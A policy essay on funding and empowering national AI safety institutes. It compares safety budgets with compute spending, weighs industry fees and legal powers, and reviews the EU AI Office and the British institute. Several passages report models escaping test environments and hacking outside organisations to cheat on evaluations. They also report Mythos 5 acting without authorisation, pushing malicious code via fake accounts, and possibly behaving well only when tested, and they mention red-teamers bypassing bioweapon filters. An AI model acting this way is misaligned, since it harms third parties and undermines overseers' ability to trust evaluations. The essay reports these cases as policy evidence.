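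The remaining option is to bargain for access to chips and models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings. A country whose firms and hospitals rely on such models has an obvious interest in firmer terms. Chatham House warns that a country siding with a superpower is betting that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises countries that do so to put the terms in writing and keep other options open.

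Leicht thinks most middle powers have hardly tried to bargain. The Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import, and governments in the lower tiers barely reacted in public. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, negotiated an export deal that those rules would have prohibited, and the Trump administration scrapped the rules. Liu warns that using supply chains as a weapon can backfire. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers, which left Japan with less leverage.

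### What a safety budget would add

Canada, South Korea and the EU all made large commitments to AI in the second half of 2026. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026) describes the new phase of Canada's C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies rent computing power. The government had just added C$700 million, and *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the programme runs until March 2030. The addition therefore comes to about C$210 million a year, 21 times the Canadian institute's budget. It is separate from the sum of up to C$700 million that the Government of Canada (2025) had already set aside for building data centres.

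South Korea's programme is far larger. Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, reports a proposal to spend ₩21.3 trillion on semiconductors, "physical AI" (robots and other machines) and AI data centres, up 97% in a year. This is not purely an AI budget, because it includes chips. Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, converts the ₩21.3 trillion to about $16 billion and mentions a separate ₩4.7 trillion for frontier AI projects.

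The National Assembly passed the whole 2027 budget on 2 December. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), a last-minute deal between the two main parties raised total spending ₩4.1 trillion above the government's proposal. The increase is about $3.1 billion, or 27 times the combined known annual budgets of the world's safety institutes.

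The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives a split of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest of the public money depends on a long-term budget that member states have yet to agree. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that governments will spend the money on computing time, so that investors can count on a large customer.

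The table shows how much each programme would grow if a government closed its safety institute, or gave up the AI Office, and moved all the money to that programme. It also includes the defensive part of Britain's October 2026 security package: biosecurity, the National Cyber Shield and the centre for critical infrastructure.

| Rival use | Its public money | Safety money that could move | Growth |
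|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's computing fund | about C$210m a year | C$10m a year | 5% |
| South Korea's chips, physical AI and data centres | about $16bn in 2027 | undisclosed; $80m if it matched Britain's | 0.5% |
| EU computing centres | up to €10bn | €46.5m, once | 0.5% |
| British defence against attacks | £295m | £120m, the institute's share of the package | 41% |

Moving safety budgets to the South Korean and European programmes would hardly change them. If every government with a known safety budget gave all of it to South Korea's programme, that programme would grow by 0.7%. Brookings doubts that even national projects in the low billions will alter the strategic balance, and sums in the tens of millions are even less likely to. Procedural delays hold these projects back too. In November, EuroHPC JU moved one of the deadlines in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial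 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) to February 2027 because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures.

In Canada, moving the institute's C$10 million a year to the computing fund would make a noticeable difference to a few companies. The fund supports projects costing between C$100,000 and C$5 million and pays up to 80% of the cost if the computing provider is Canadian, so the money would cover its share of two or three of the largest projects each year. The Canadian government doesn't seem to regard computing and AI safety as alternatives, since NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) describes a budget that backs 500 megawatts of domestic computing and also funds AI governance.

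In British defence, by contrast, an extra £120 million would make a visible difference, since the programmes together have £295 million. They also guard against some of the same dangers that the institute tests for. Ministers could reasonably argue about how to divide the money between the two. Defence already gets about two and a half times as much of the package as the institute does, so the government has gone some way towards Leicht's priorities without giving up on testing.

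Rival uses of the money that rely on small teams of experts could gain even more. A government doesn't need billions to negotiate over chips and model access, plan for job losses, or work out which public services an AI-assisted attacker would target. Assuming, for illustration, that a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, the Australian institute's A$7.5 million would pay for 30 of them. That would be a large addition to most governments' AI strategy staff. The opportunity cost of a safety budget is therefore highest where the alternative is also cheap and needs the same people, which comparisons with data centres don't show.

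### Letting Britain do the testing

Someone who thinks testing is worthwhile can still object to paying for it, because other countries benefit whenever a company fixes a fault that British testers found. If Britain also publishes its methods and results, other governments can read them for free. On this view, a second institute spends public money repeating Britain's work, and a treasury would do better to fund something that no other country will provide.

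This free-rider argument is strong if the second institute would run the same tests as the first, but weaker if it would work differently. Suppose one team finds half of the serious faults in a model. A second, equally good team whose results are independent of the first team's finds half of the remaining faults, which raises the total to 75%. A third raises it to 87.5%. If the second team copies the first team's methods, it finds mostly the same faults and the total stays near 50%. Even when the teams work independently, each adds less than the one before, so there is a limit to how many general-purpose testers the world needs.

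The argument also assumes that Britain publishes what it finds, but a responsible tester keeps the most dangerous findings quiet. When the British institute's experts got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, the company needed to know exactly how they had done it, but the public should not be told. Britain decides which governments hear such details, which is the dependence on allies that Sadler warned about. Australia, a close intelligence partner, would probably hear more than most countries. Having its own testers could help it hear more still, because officials share secrets more readily with people who can use them and offer something in return. That is a guess about how governments behave, and confirming it would take evidence of what Britain has shared and with whom.

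Local languages and systems are a stronger reason for a country to do some of its own testing. A British team has little reason to check whether a model's safeguards still work in Korean, or what an AI agent can do inside Australia's Medicare portal. Testers can do most of this work on models that are already on sale, so it doesn't require a large budget or privileged access.

Some countries also have their own models. According to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, with another four from South Korea in the first half of 2026. If the ₩4.7 trillion for frontier projects produces better models, someone will have to test them, and South Korea has more reason to do so than Britain. Spending on domestic AI therefore increases the need for domestic testing, so it is odd to present the two as alternatives.

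A government also needs its own experts to use other people's results. Suppose a British report finds that a model gives moderate help to someone planning a cyber attack. An official in Canberra has to judge whether the test was realistic, whether it covered the software that Australian hospitals use, and whether the company's later update makes the report out of date. Without expert advice, the official must either trust the report completely or ignore it. But perhaps ten good people could assess such reports well, a small fraction of Britain's technical staff. The need for expertise therefore justifies a small institute but gives little support to the A$100 million a year that Chaney wants.

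Free riding also depends on Britain continuing to pay. A British chancellor looking for savings could ask why Britain spends so much more per head than Australia. So far Britain has kept paying, and it announced more money in October 2026. Other governments may still want protection in case Britain cuts its funding, and they could get it more cheaply by pooling their testing. Brookings lists testing among the efforts that middle powers might share.

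### Impossible, poor value or short of people

People who would spend the money elsewhere often conflate three claims. They say that a middle power can't influence frontier development at all, that it can but the influence is poor value for money, or that the money is trivial but the use of skilled staff is not. A government that believes influence is impossible should close the part of its institute that tries to change models. If it thinks influence is possible but poor value, it should compare the price with that of other uses of the money. If its concern is skilled staff, it should focus on whom the institute hires and hardly worry about the budget.

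The claim of impossibility is the easiest to refute, because one good counterexample is enough. Britain is a middle power, and companies already try to close the gaps its testers find, so the claim is false for small repairs. Leicht could answer that companies accept advice when it is easy to follow but would resist any major sacrifice. The decisive evidence would be a company that delayed a release, withheld a feature or weakened a product only because of a middle power's findings. Repeated refusals to make such sacrifices after clear warnings would support Leicht.

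In places, Leicht argues something closer to poor value. He accepts that the EU's rules for advanced models brought some transparency, but doubts that the gain over a Californian law was worth the effort. Judging an institute the same way would require knowing how many serious faults its testers find that the company would have missed, and how long each repair protects people before a downloadable model offers the same dangerous help. If the British institute found 20 such faults a year, finding each one would cost £3 million. That could be a bargain if the repair prevents a major attack, but a waste if the same abilities are free to download three months later. It is just as uncertain how many attacks another £3 million of hospital security would prevent.

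The claim about staff could be true even where the budget is tiny. If a country had 50 people who understood frontier models well enough to advise a minister, an institute that hired 20 of them would take 40% of the national supply while using a thousandth of a percent of the federal budget. Whether this does harm depends on what the 20 would otherwise have done. The country loses something if they would have worked on defending the power grid, but gains if they would have moved to San Francisco.

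Leicht gives some support to both possibilities. He says the safety movement has too few capable people to add his programme to its present work, so it has to choose between them. But he also says a "staggeringly high" number of bright people who want to help their home countries end up working on American policy, or on attempts to steer development, because nobody offers them anything else. If that is right, a well-run national institute could increase the number of capable people working at home.

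Recruitment records could settle much of this. A bigger budget would help an institute that turns away good applicants for lack of money. But if posts stay empty for months at competitive pay, the institute is short of people, and doubling its budget would mostly raise salaries. It would also help to know where successful applicants came from and what other offers they had.

Political attention is harder to measure. A prime minister can deal with only a few AI questions in a year, and one who spends a summit on safety commitments may not have time to discuss chips. As evidence that attention is scarce, Leicht notes that most governments accepted the American export tiers with little protest. Yet he singles out Britain as the middle power that best understands where AI is heading, and Britain has by far the largest safety institute. The institute may have helped ministers understand, or ministers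 who already understood may have been more willing to fund it. Either way, Britain's safety work doesn't seem to have crowded out its thinking about AI strategy. A better test would be whether Canada and Australia bargain harder for chips and models once they have institutes to advise them.

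## The case for legal powers and industry fees

A government can pass a law that requires AI companies to hand over information and submit their models for testing, with a penalty for refusing, instead of bargaining with them. Supporters of this approach think legal powers matter much more than a safety institute's budget, because even a large team of experts can do little with a model that the company won't show them. They usually also think the companies should pay for the oversight, since the companies create the risk and earn the profits.

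One can accept either claim without the other. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but runs on public money. A company could also pay outside testers even if no law required it to give them access.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides which version of a model outsiders see, how long they can test it, and whether they may do so with the safeguards switched off. It can cut the testing short if a release is running late, and a new chief executive can end it altogether. The British institute also works on these terms.

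Voluntary schemes also miss any company that prefers to stay out. The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with its rules for general-purpose models, but signing it is optional. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta did not sign. If the rules behind the code were also optional, the EU would have no way to find out whether Meta's models are more dangerous than the others.

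Relying on companies' goodwill can affect what testers report. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes the fear that institutes will lose their independence because they need good relations with companies to get access. An institute that embarrasses a company might be refused access to that company's next model, so its staff have a reason to word their findings gently even if nobody asks them to.

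Legal powers also have drawbacks. A company that cooperates by choice may mention things an outsider wouldn't know to ask about, whereas lawyers replying to a formal request tend to answer only the question. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, suggests that the AI Office may find it harder to win companies' trust because it also enforces the law. Some companies told CFG they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, so expertise can get a government some access without legal powers.

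### Industry fees

An industry fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for their own supervision. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) towards the cost of reviewing their applications to sell new drugs. According to the agency's summary, *FDA at a Glance*, industry fees covered 46% of its roughly $6 billion budget in the early 2020s, and about 65% of its work on human drugs. Financial regulators often rely on fees even more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its whole budget from the firms it supervises.

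The AI industry could easily afford this. A levy of 0.01% on the $700 billion that five US companies were expected to invest in 2026 would raise $70 million, nearly as much as the British institute's annual budget. The levy would also ease the free-rider problem, because no government would have to pay for the testing.

The usual objection is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. The FDA's history partly supports this, though the problem seems to come from the conditions attached to the fees. In return for them, the agency agreed to deadlines for reviewing drugs, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed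 some of the data. If the finding is right, an AI regulator should accept fees from companies but not commit to review deadlines, which are probably what the companies would most want in return.

A fee-funded regulator also depends more on each company when fewer companies pay. Hundreds of drug companies pay the FDA, so it can risk annoying any one of them. Perhaps five or ten companies would pay most of the fees for frontier AI. If five paid equal shares and one left the market, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. The government can reduce this danger by setting the regulator's budget first and then dividing the bill among whichever companies remain.

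Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission already charges the largest platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of each one's worldwide annual net income. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no similar levy on companies that make general-purpose models. Copying the Digital Services Act formula would be a mistake, because a company that makes a loss would pay nothing, and some leading AI developers have made very large losses. A charge on revenue or on computing used for training would avoid this. The Commission would also need to draft the charge carefully. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

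### Audits and compulsory testing

A government can also require companies to hire outside auditors. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a law, the state needs only enough staff to read the reports and act on them.

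Under this system, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

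Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, so the percentage won't apply to AI. But AI auditors would have the same incentive, and it should be stronger where a handful of clients provide most of the work. The remedy is also cheap, because companies can still pay for the audits as long as the money goes through a common fund and the regulator picks the auditor. The government would need its own testers to repeat a sample of the work, which is a cost that company-paid audits were meant to avoid.

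Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more demanding plan for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. An audit that mainly checks whether a company followed its own procedures may miss a danger those procedures don't cover. Testers who work on the model itself are more likely to find it. If the law also made companies pay for the testers and their computing, most of the cost would no longer fall on the public budget.

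David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A captured regulator serves the companies it supervises, often by keeping out their competitors. This is a reasonable worry when a company asks for rules that it can afford and others can't. If compulsory testing cost €10 million a year, Alphabet would spend about 0.003% of its turnover on it, while a start-up with sales of €100 million would spend 10%. A law can largely solve this by exempting small developers, as the Illinois audit requirement does. It is harder, for voluntary institutes as well as regulators, to stop large companies from influencing what the tests contain, especially if most people who know how to design them have worked for those companies.

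### Would the companies leave?

A company will leave a country if obeying its rules costs more than the business there is worth. The EU, with about 450 million people, can therefore ask much more of companies than Australia can.

Two earlier disputes suggest how much a middle power can demand of large technology companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after it had given users more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training, and had added an age check. Canada had less success with a law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 rather than pay.

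Italy asked OpenAI for changes that were a small burden compared with losing the Italian market. Canada wanted regular payments from Meta, which had to consider how many other countries would demand the same. A small country that requires a safety report, particularly one the company has already written for the EU, is in a position more like Italy's, but charging a large fee would put it closer to Canada's.

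If AI companies earned A$1 billion a year in Australia, a 0.75% levy on that revenue would cover the Australian institute's present A$7.5 million budget. Kate Chaney's A$100 million would require a 10% levy, and the companies would probably pass much of it on to Australian customers or consider leaving. Industry fees could therefore pay for a small institute like Australia's, but probably not for one the size of Britain's. The Australian government will have to decide how much of its proposed regulator's cost to charge to the companies.

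### What the EU can demand

The EU is the best test of this position because it has a large market and, since 2 August 2026, the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The rules had already applied for a year, but the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

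Christoph explains that the office begins by demanding documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must give the evaluators access, including to source code. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix it and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

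The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For withholding information or refusing access to a model, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million. No institute that relies on voluntary access can impose comparable fines.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties.

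Two incidents over the summer soon gave the office a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they did it to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

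Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent binding requests, according to Euronews reporting described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is good evidence for legal powers, because even cooperative companies didn't offer everything the office wanted to know about an embarrassing failure. An institute without such powers would have had to accept that.

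The requests have produced replies, but no penalty or order to change anything. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, it hadn't opened them. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

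The law may not cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when they lost control of them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's powers are weakest in the months before a release, when a company knows least about what its model will do. A voluntary institute with early access could then get information that the EU has no right to demand.

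The Commission may still win the argument, and lawmakers would learn which gap to close even from an unsuccessful case. But Christoph points out that none of the first cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. AI companies can replace their models several times in two years, so a company could pay a fine long after the model that broke the rules had become obsolete. Orders to fix a model would have to come much faster to prevent harm.

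### What the office costs and what it can fine

Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The only budget figure for the AI Office is the €46.5 million for setting it up, but its staff numbers give a rough idea of its running costs. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. At an assumed €150,000 per person including overheads, the office would cost about €21 million a year and the safety unit about €6 million.

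| Item | Amount | Years of the whole office's staff costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit's staff for a year (estimate) | €6m | 0.3 |
| Whole office's staff for a year (estimate) | €21m | 1 |
| Money to set up the office | €46.5m | 2.2 |
| Maximum fine, company with turnover under €500m | €15m | 0.7 |
| Maximum fine for Alphabet for withholding information or access | over €3bn | over 140 |
| Maximum fine for Alphabet | over €9bn | over 420 |

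The comparison makes legal powers look like a better bargain than they are, because a maximum fine is a deterrent rather than income. Commission fines go into the EU's general budget, so the office couldn't spend the money on testers. This is probably for the best, since a regulator funded by fines would have a reason to look for breaches instead of preventing them.

The threat works only if companies believe it. Suppose a safety measure would cost Alphabet €90 million and the company cared only about money. If it expected the maximum fine of €9 billion for going without the measure, a 1% chance of punishment would be enough to make it comply. If it expected a fine of €120 million, the amount X paid, the chance would have to be 75%. Alphabet is far larger than X and would probably face a larger fine, but the real deterrent is still much weaker than the maximum suggests.

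Politics further weakens the EU's influence over AI companies. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump, whose government can use export controls to keep American models out of Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that the Commission's leaders haven't decided whether to step up regulation, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries don't follow. Anton Leicht's warning that Washington will defend its companies therefore applies to the EU too, although this pressure hasn't stopped the AI Office from demanding information.

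The chance of punishment also depends on staff. Someone has to notice that a safety report leaves out an important test, run that test, and defend the result against the company's experts. Spending on a better team therefore makes every existing legal power more useful. Doubling the maximum fine does nothing if the office can't detect a breach.

### Short of testers

The AI Office has grown, but its safety unit is small for what it has to do. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in July 2026, and the New York Times reported about 40 in the autumn. McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit didn't double, so most of them either hadn't arrived by autumn or went to other units. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. The British institute has no law to enforce, yet it has more than twice as many technical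 staff as the EU unit's entire staff.

Outside estimates of what the EU needs are much higher. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four times the present unit. As early as December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. Voss and Pour Demain both favour stronger enforcement, so one might discount their numbers somewhat. But the AI Office is also looking for help. In the summer of 2026 Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced a call to build up its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cyber security. She said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that she aimed to have this working by 2027. The EU will therefore have had the power to demand access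 to a model for at least five months before the extra capacity to test one is ready.

Some of this work can go to outsiders. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can warn the office about serious risks, and has invited bids for technical help, including testing AI agents. But part-time advisers and contractors don't replace permanent staff, who have to decide what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. Qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer than the office's own staff, according to Christoph.

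Pay is only one reason the EU AI Office is short of staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, but AI companies still offer far more. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the British institute can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

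The most senior technical job was especially hard to fill. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the office still had no lead scientific adviser in May 2025, though Mätzler notes that it has since appointed one. Dozens of people had applied, so a lack of interest wasn't the whole problem. The long vacancy suggests that passing a law may not be enough to attract the people needed to enforce it.

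An industry fee would help the AI Office pay more and hire more people. At €150,000 each, 160 supervisors would cost €24 million a year, less than 0.01% of Alphabet's turnover. The fee wouldn't shorten the hiring process or let the office employ Canadians or Britons. To fix those problems, the EU would have to change its staff rules or follow CFG's suggestion to leave enforcement to the AI Office and give the technical work to a new institution. A separate testing body would probably improve enforcement more than a higher maximum fine would, if the companies funded it and it could hire more freely and call on the office's legal powers.

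## Does public money buy access to AI models? The British record

People who favour a small safety budget, people who would spend the money differently and people who prefer legal powers disagree about four questions of fact: whether public money buys access to AI models, whether access changes what companies do, how small a useful budget can be, and whether countries can pool their budgets. Britain offers the most evidence on the first two, because it has spent far more than any other government on testing models and has no law that makes companies hand them over.

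### The budget since 2023

Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the British institute that November, and the government promised to fund it at the 2024/25 level every year for the rest of the decade if the need lasted.

Since then, published figures for the annual budget have ranged from £50 million in CSIS's 2024 survey to £66 million on the AI Security Institute's website. The first figure fits 2024/25 and the second is the budget for 2025/26, so they don't conflict.

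| Sum | Years it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| £100m for the taskforce, announced in April 2023 | probably 2023/24 and 2024/25 | £50m |
| £66m | 2025/26 | £66m |
| £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m |
| £360m, the total reported in May 2026 | not stated; probably 2024/25 to 2029/30 | £60m |
| £120m, announced on 24 October 2026 | not stated | £30m if spread over four years |

The £360 million that The New York Times reported overlaps with the other rows. It probably covers spending from 2024/25 onward, because £50 million, £66 million and £240 million add up to £356 million. If the taskforce's first year cost another £50 million, Britain's commitments up to 2030 totalled £406 million before the October announcement and now total £526 million.

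Most of that money is still unspent. By the end of March 2026, the institute and the taskforce before it had received about £166 million. That is the sum to compare with the institute's best-known achievement, its test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026.

### What the money bought

The money first paid for staff. According to the AI Security Institute's own timeline, the taskforce had recruited an advisory board and agreed four research partnerships within eleven weeks. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan put the number of technical experts at over a hundred.

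In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. The taskforce had money by then but hardly any testers, so its work can't have persuaded the companies to make this promise. The access itself took longer. The institute dates its first tests of unreleased models to the winter of 2023/24, but Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have allowed anything close to testing before release. That November and December, the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

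Companies may have given more access because the testing team got better. But everyone may also have needed a year to work out the procedures, and the American institute took part in the same tests on a much smaller budget.

By May 2026, the British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times. Its team that attacks safeguards took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such test results are better evidence about a model's safety than a company's own assurances would be.

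Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that got to test the model. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so confirmation from an institute with no such interest was useful.

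Around that time, the institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Errors accumulate over that many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry will complete all 32 only 3% of the time. To succeed in half its attempts, it needs to get each step right about 98% of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, so they don't need to be that reliable, but finishing the attack still takes much more than knowing a few hacking tricks. The simulation is weaker evidence of how a model would do against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and respond.

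A test like this is cheap compared with the institute's budget. £60 million divided among 100 technical staff is £600,000 per person per year, including computing, grants and overheads. At that rate, if 20 people worked on a model for ten days, the test would cost about £550,000, or less than 1% of the annual budget. Most of the money therefore pays to keep a trained team and working equipment ready to test a model at short notice. The six days between the announcement and the findings would have been too short to recruit that team.

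### What companies changed

Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Anthropic described one repair in a September 2025 post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It had let British and American government testers attack the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make weapons, including biological ones. The testers found a general way around the filters, and Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that method.

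OpenAI published a similar account the same month. British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some led to technical fixes.

These are real changes, but the companies had their own reasons to make them. Both want filters that work, and these accounts make both look responsible. Neither said that it had delayed a release or given up revenue because of a British finding. Anthropic did decide to keep Mythos from the public, but it announced that decision six days before the institute published anything. The institute might have influenced the decision in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

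In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 British tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). That 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, where the tasks are different. In one incident, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

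Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why newer models did so. One explanation is that training had improved, in which case findings like these may be helping companies build safer models. The other is that newer models have only become better at detecting tests and behaving well during them, in which case the better results reflect a flaw in the measurement and nobody is any safer. The institute was already studying whether models can detect tests, which looks like a sensible use of public money.

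The incident also reflects badly on the institute's precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic are in trouble with the European Commission because their models got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In this case, a model reached an outsider during a government test. Safer test environments cost money, so part of the extra £120 million could well go on them.

### What the institute can't see or say

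Knowing how Anthropic trained the newer models would help explain why they behaved better. But the institute mostly studies finished products, and The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create their top models. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be true if companies describe their safety plans and methods in general terms but withhold the training data and the details of the process.

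It also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. That is right for findings that would help an attacker, but it makes the institute hard to judge. Outsiders know that every leading model had major gaps, but not how many there were, how many the companies closed, or how long the repairs lasted. A yearly count of serious findings and repairs, without technical details, would give taxpayers a much better idea of what they get for £60 million.

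Pay is a constraint that the government could ease itself. If all 100 technical staff earned the £145,000 maximum for jobs below senior level, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 24% of the budget. Raising those salaries by half would cost another £7.25 million a year, about a quarter of what the new money would provide each year if it lasts four years. So the budget isn't the main obstacle to higher pay. Even then, salaries would be far below the multimillion-dollar packages that some of the institute's staff turned down. The institute's annual budget would cover less than two and a half days of Anthropic's operating expenses, which Reuters puts at more than $12 billion for last year.

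The institute's most important limit is its lack of regulatory power. In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate had only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that laws need expert institutions to back them, which is a good reason to pay testers. But the 1833 act also gave inspectors the right to enter mills, whereas AI companies can still refuse the institute access.

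The government's latest plans wouldn't change that. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a report that ministers would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The official announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), promises only to consider stronger protections, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Such rules would tell the government more about what goes wrong in hospitals and power companies, but wouldn't give the institute a right to test a model.

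### Explanations other than money

Britain has the biggest budget and the best access, but its other advantages could explain the access. The table compares Britain with governments that did not get Mythos in April 2026. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Government | Known annual budget | Testing body since | In Five Eyes | Mythos in April 2026 |
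|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $80m | 2023 | yes | yes |
| Singapore | $8m | 2024 | no | no |
| Canada | $7m | 2024 | yes | no |
| Australia | $5m | 2026 | yes | no |
| Japan | undisclosed | 2024 | no | no |
| European Union | undisclosed | 2024 | no | no |

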